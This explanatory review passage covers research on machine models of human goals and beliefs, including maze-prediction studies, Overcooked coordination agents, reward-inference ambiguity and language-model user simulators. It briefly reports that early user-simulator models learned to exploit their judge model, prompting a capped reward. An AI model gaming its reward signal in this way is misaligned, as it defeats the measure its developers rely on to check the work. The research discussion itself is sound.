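Nguyen and Gonzalez then gave the task to 198 people recruited online. In each of 20 practice episodes, participants watched an agent walk half of its route, predicted its next step and its goal, and then saw the rest. Afterwards they made the same two predictions for six new mazes. Like the model, they were less accurate in complex mazes than in simple ones. Their average accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's for either prediction at any level of complexity. The researchers conclude that the model's inferences align very well with those of a human observer.

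Equal accuracy shows only a loose alignment between people and the model. A person and the model could each name the right object in three of six mazes without ever being right about the same maze. The observed agents also went to a nearer object by mistake more often in complex mazes, which made them harder for any observer to predict. Comparing the answers maze by maze, including the wrong ones, would test the claim better. The model also had 500 episodes to learn from, while the participants had 20.

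The participants also answered questions about nested beliefs, false beliefs and other people's viewpoints. Their scores did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted the agents. With only four questions on each skill, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The result is also consistent with people being able to predict these agents mostly by noticing which object the agents pick.

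An observer that is meant to judge as people do should also make the same mistakes. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* models people who played repeated games of rock, paper, scissors against computer opponents. They readily exploited an opponent that always played rock after paper, but struggled to detect more complex patterns in a sequence of moves. A network trained to minimise its prediction error would learn those patterns if it could, and would then be a worse model of people because it would predict the opponent better than they do.

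### Working with people in a shared kitchen

Most evidence on whether such models help an agent work with people comes from the game Overcooked. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing the game and trained a behaviour-cloning model on the recordings. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this model as its partner. They trained other agents only with copies of themselves or with a population of artificial partners.

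Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves. They did much worse with the human model, because their strategies relied on a partner playing as they did. The agent trained with a clone of human play coordinated better. A study with real players showed the same pattern, but less strongly, so part of the advantage with the human model may come from learning to play with a particular imitation of people.

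Strouse, McKee and colleagues reached a different result in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained a pool of artificial players and kept copies from different stages of training, so the pool included beginners and experts. They trained one agent to cooperate with the whole pool. It scored higher with human partners than agents trained through self-play, with a standard population, or with a model that had learned to imitate people. The human players also preferred it.

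The agent from the varied pool had never learned from human play, so an agent can cooperate well with people without an accurate model of them. It may only need to cope with a partner who is slow, makes mistakes or prefers the other side of the kitchen. Human data may still be useful, because a behaviour clone trained on limited recordings may be a poor substitute for a person. The clone can also reach situations that no recorded player met, where its actions may be arbitrary.

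Later work combines the two approaches. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), Liang, Chen and colleagues train a network that can generate many different partners, each set by a vector representing a style of play. The network can learn from artificial players, people or both, and a small amount of human data can shift the generated partners towards human styles. Agents trained with these partners did better in tests with human teammates, whether the network had learned from people or from programs. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the kitchens instead. An agent trained in a very large number of generated layouts cooperated with people better than agents trained by competing methods.

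These studies measure the team's score or the players' opinions, which depend on both the agent's own skill and how well it understands its partner. An agent that ignored its partner but cooked quickly could also raise the score. To show that the observer's predictions help, researchers have to remove or shuffle them while keeping the rest of the agent the same, as Sequeira and colleagues did with artificial teammates in ToMCAT. The household experiment with MindZero came closer to such a test with people because it compared trained and untrained versions of the same small model, but it covered only four tasks.

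### One walk, two explanations

Even an observer that predicts people's actions perfectly may be wrong about their goals and beliefs. Suppose a woman walks past a nearby café to one further away. She may prefer the far café, or she may think that the near one is closed. Let the prior probabilities be 0.3 for the preference and 0.1 for the belief, independent of each other, and suppose that either is enough to make her walk on and that otherwise she would stop at the near café. Then

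P(walks past) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37

P(prefers the far café | walks past) = 0.3 / 0.37 = 0.81

P(thinks the near café is closed | walks past) = 0.1 / 0.37 = 0.27

The two results add up to more than 1 because both explanations can be true at once. Watching her take the same walk every day does not change either result, as long as her preference and belief stay the same, because both explanations predict each walk.

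The conclusion therefore depends on the priors, and behaviour of this kind cannot correct them. Imagine a second town in which the two prior probabilities are the other way round:

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: prefers the far café | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Prior: thinks the near café is closed | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Walks past the near café | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Prefers the far café, given that she walks past | 0.81 | 0.27 |
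| Thinks the near café is closed, given that she walks past | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Still walks past once she learns that it is open | 0.81 | 0.27 |

An observer trained on walks in the first town would predict walks in the second equally well. The difference between the towns appears only when something changes what people know, such as a large "open" sign. A helper who had seen only the walks couldn't tell the towns apart either, yet telling the woman that the near café is open would change her route with a probability of 0.19 in the first town and 0.73 in the second.

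The ToMnet's belief head avoids this ambiguity because simulated agents report their beliefs during training. With people, researchers have to ask them or arrange a situation in which the explanations lead to different actions. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes an experiment that did both. Children said which of six targets they meant to hit with a toy gun, and the experimenter secretly controlled which one they hit. Typically developing four-year-olds could still name the target they had intended. An observer that saw only the hits would have attributed the wrong intention to the children.

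### Why simplicity does not settle it

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work when the agent may be irrational. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions:

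π = p(R)

Ng and Russell had assumed a perfect planner, and many rewards still fitted the behaviour. If the planner is unknown too, the range of explanations becomes much wider. The woman may value the far café and plan well. She may instead dislike it and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would serve her. If p′ is the planner that reverses the reward before planning, so that p′(R) = p(−R), then

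p′(−R) = p(R)

and the two explanations predict exactly the same actions in every situation. A third possibility is that she values nothing and just follows a fixed routine.

These alternatives are not much more complicated than the sensible explanation, though they sound absurd. Reversing a reward takes one short instruction, and a fixed routine needs no reward function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong, and cannot infer them from behaviour and a preference for simplicity. An observer can predict the next action in familiar conditions without separating p from R, but a helper has to separate them because it should serve the person's goals without copying their mistakes.

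In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an observer could learn an agent's planner from data. They simulated gridworld agents with systematic biases, such as planning short-sightedly or overestimating their chances of success. A neural network that could imitate planning learned how these agents turned rewards into moves, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards behind new behaviour.

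One version trained on some tasks in which the rewards were known. This breaks the ambiguity, because a known reward R and the observed policy π together provide evidence about the planner p. The other version had no known rewards and began by assuming that the agents were close to optimal, an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. Learning the planner could give better estimates of reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural one was much larger than this benefit. The demonstrators were programs whose biases the researchers had chosen. To apply the method to people, researchers would first have to establish what those people really wanted in enough situations to train the planner.

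### Training on records of people

Training on human data removes the need to guess which simulated agents resemble people. The largest effort of this kind is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than existing cognitive models did in nearly all the experiments. It also predicted choices in some tasks that differed from those in training.

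The held-out participants are the human equivalent of the ToMnet's held-out agents. But a transcript of an experiment lists the available options and usually states what the participant knows, while an observer of someone walking through a building has to infer both. Centaur's success also doesn't show why people choose as they do. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, have a language model write out its reasoning before predicting people's choices between risky options, and reward it for correct predictions. The predictions are strong and the explanations readable, but this reward cannot distinguish a true explanation from a false one that predicts the same choice.

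In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to imitate particular people in conversation. Their design resembles the ToMnet's. The model receives several of a person's past conversations, a summary of that person's traits and the current exchange, then writes what the person might say next. The data comes from about 1,300 chatbot users and about 1,300 Reddit users. The model was tested on users it had not been trained on.

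An earlier method rewards the model for writing something close in content to the real reply. Wang and colleagues object that the same person could have said many different things in the same situation. They instead have a second language model compare the real reply with the generated one and rate, from 1 to 7, which seems more likely to come from the user. A rating s gives the reward

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

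A rating of 4, meaning the judge cannot tell the model from the real person, earns 0.5. Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, so the model gains nothing by seeming much more human than the person. The researchers added this limit after early versions learned to exploit the judge.

In the final test, 360 people saw a user's history and two replies, and chose the one they thought was real. The table shows how often they chose the generated reply, in per cent, with margins of error of about 5 points:

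| Training method | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49 | 41 |
| Reward for similar content | 50 | 52 |
| Reward for convincing the judge | 57 | 50 |

If participants picked the model's reply 50 per cent of the time, they could not tell it from the user's own. On chat, they picked the best model's replies more often than that, which suggests that the test partly measures what people expect a user to sound like. A convincing reply can also say the opposite of what the user said. On a third set of conversations, which the model had not trained on, a language model rated how closely the replies matched the real ones in content, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.32 with the judge's reward, about the same as with the reward for similar content (0.31) and well above imitation only (0.18).

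A simulated user that sounds human may be good enough for testing a chatbot, but an assistant that has to anticipate a particular person needs well-calibrated probabilities for what that person will do next, which the ToMnet's log loss rewards. Wang and colleagues trained a version on the log-probability of the real replies, and the judge rated it lower than their method. But those ratings measure how human a reply seems, so they don't establish which version would better predict what a person will do.
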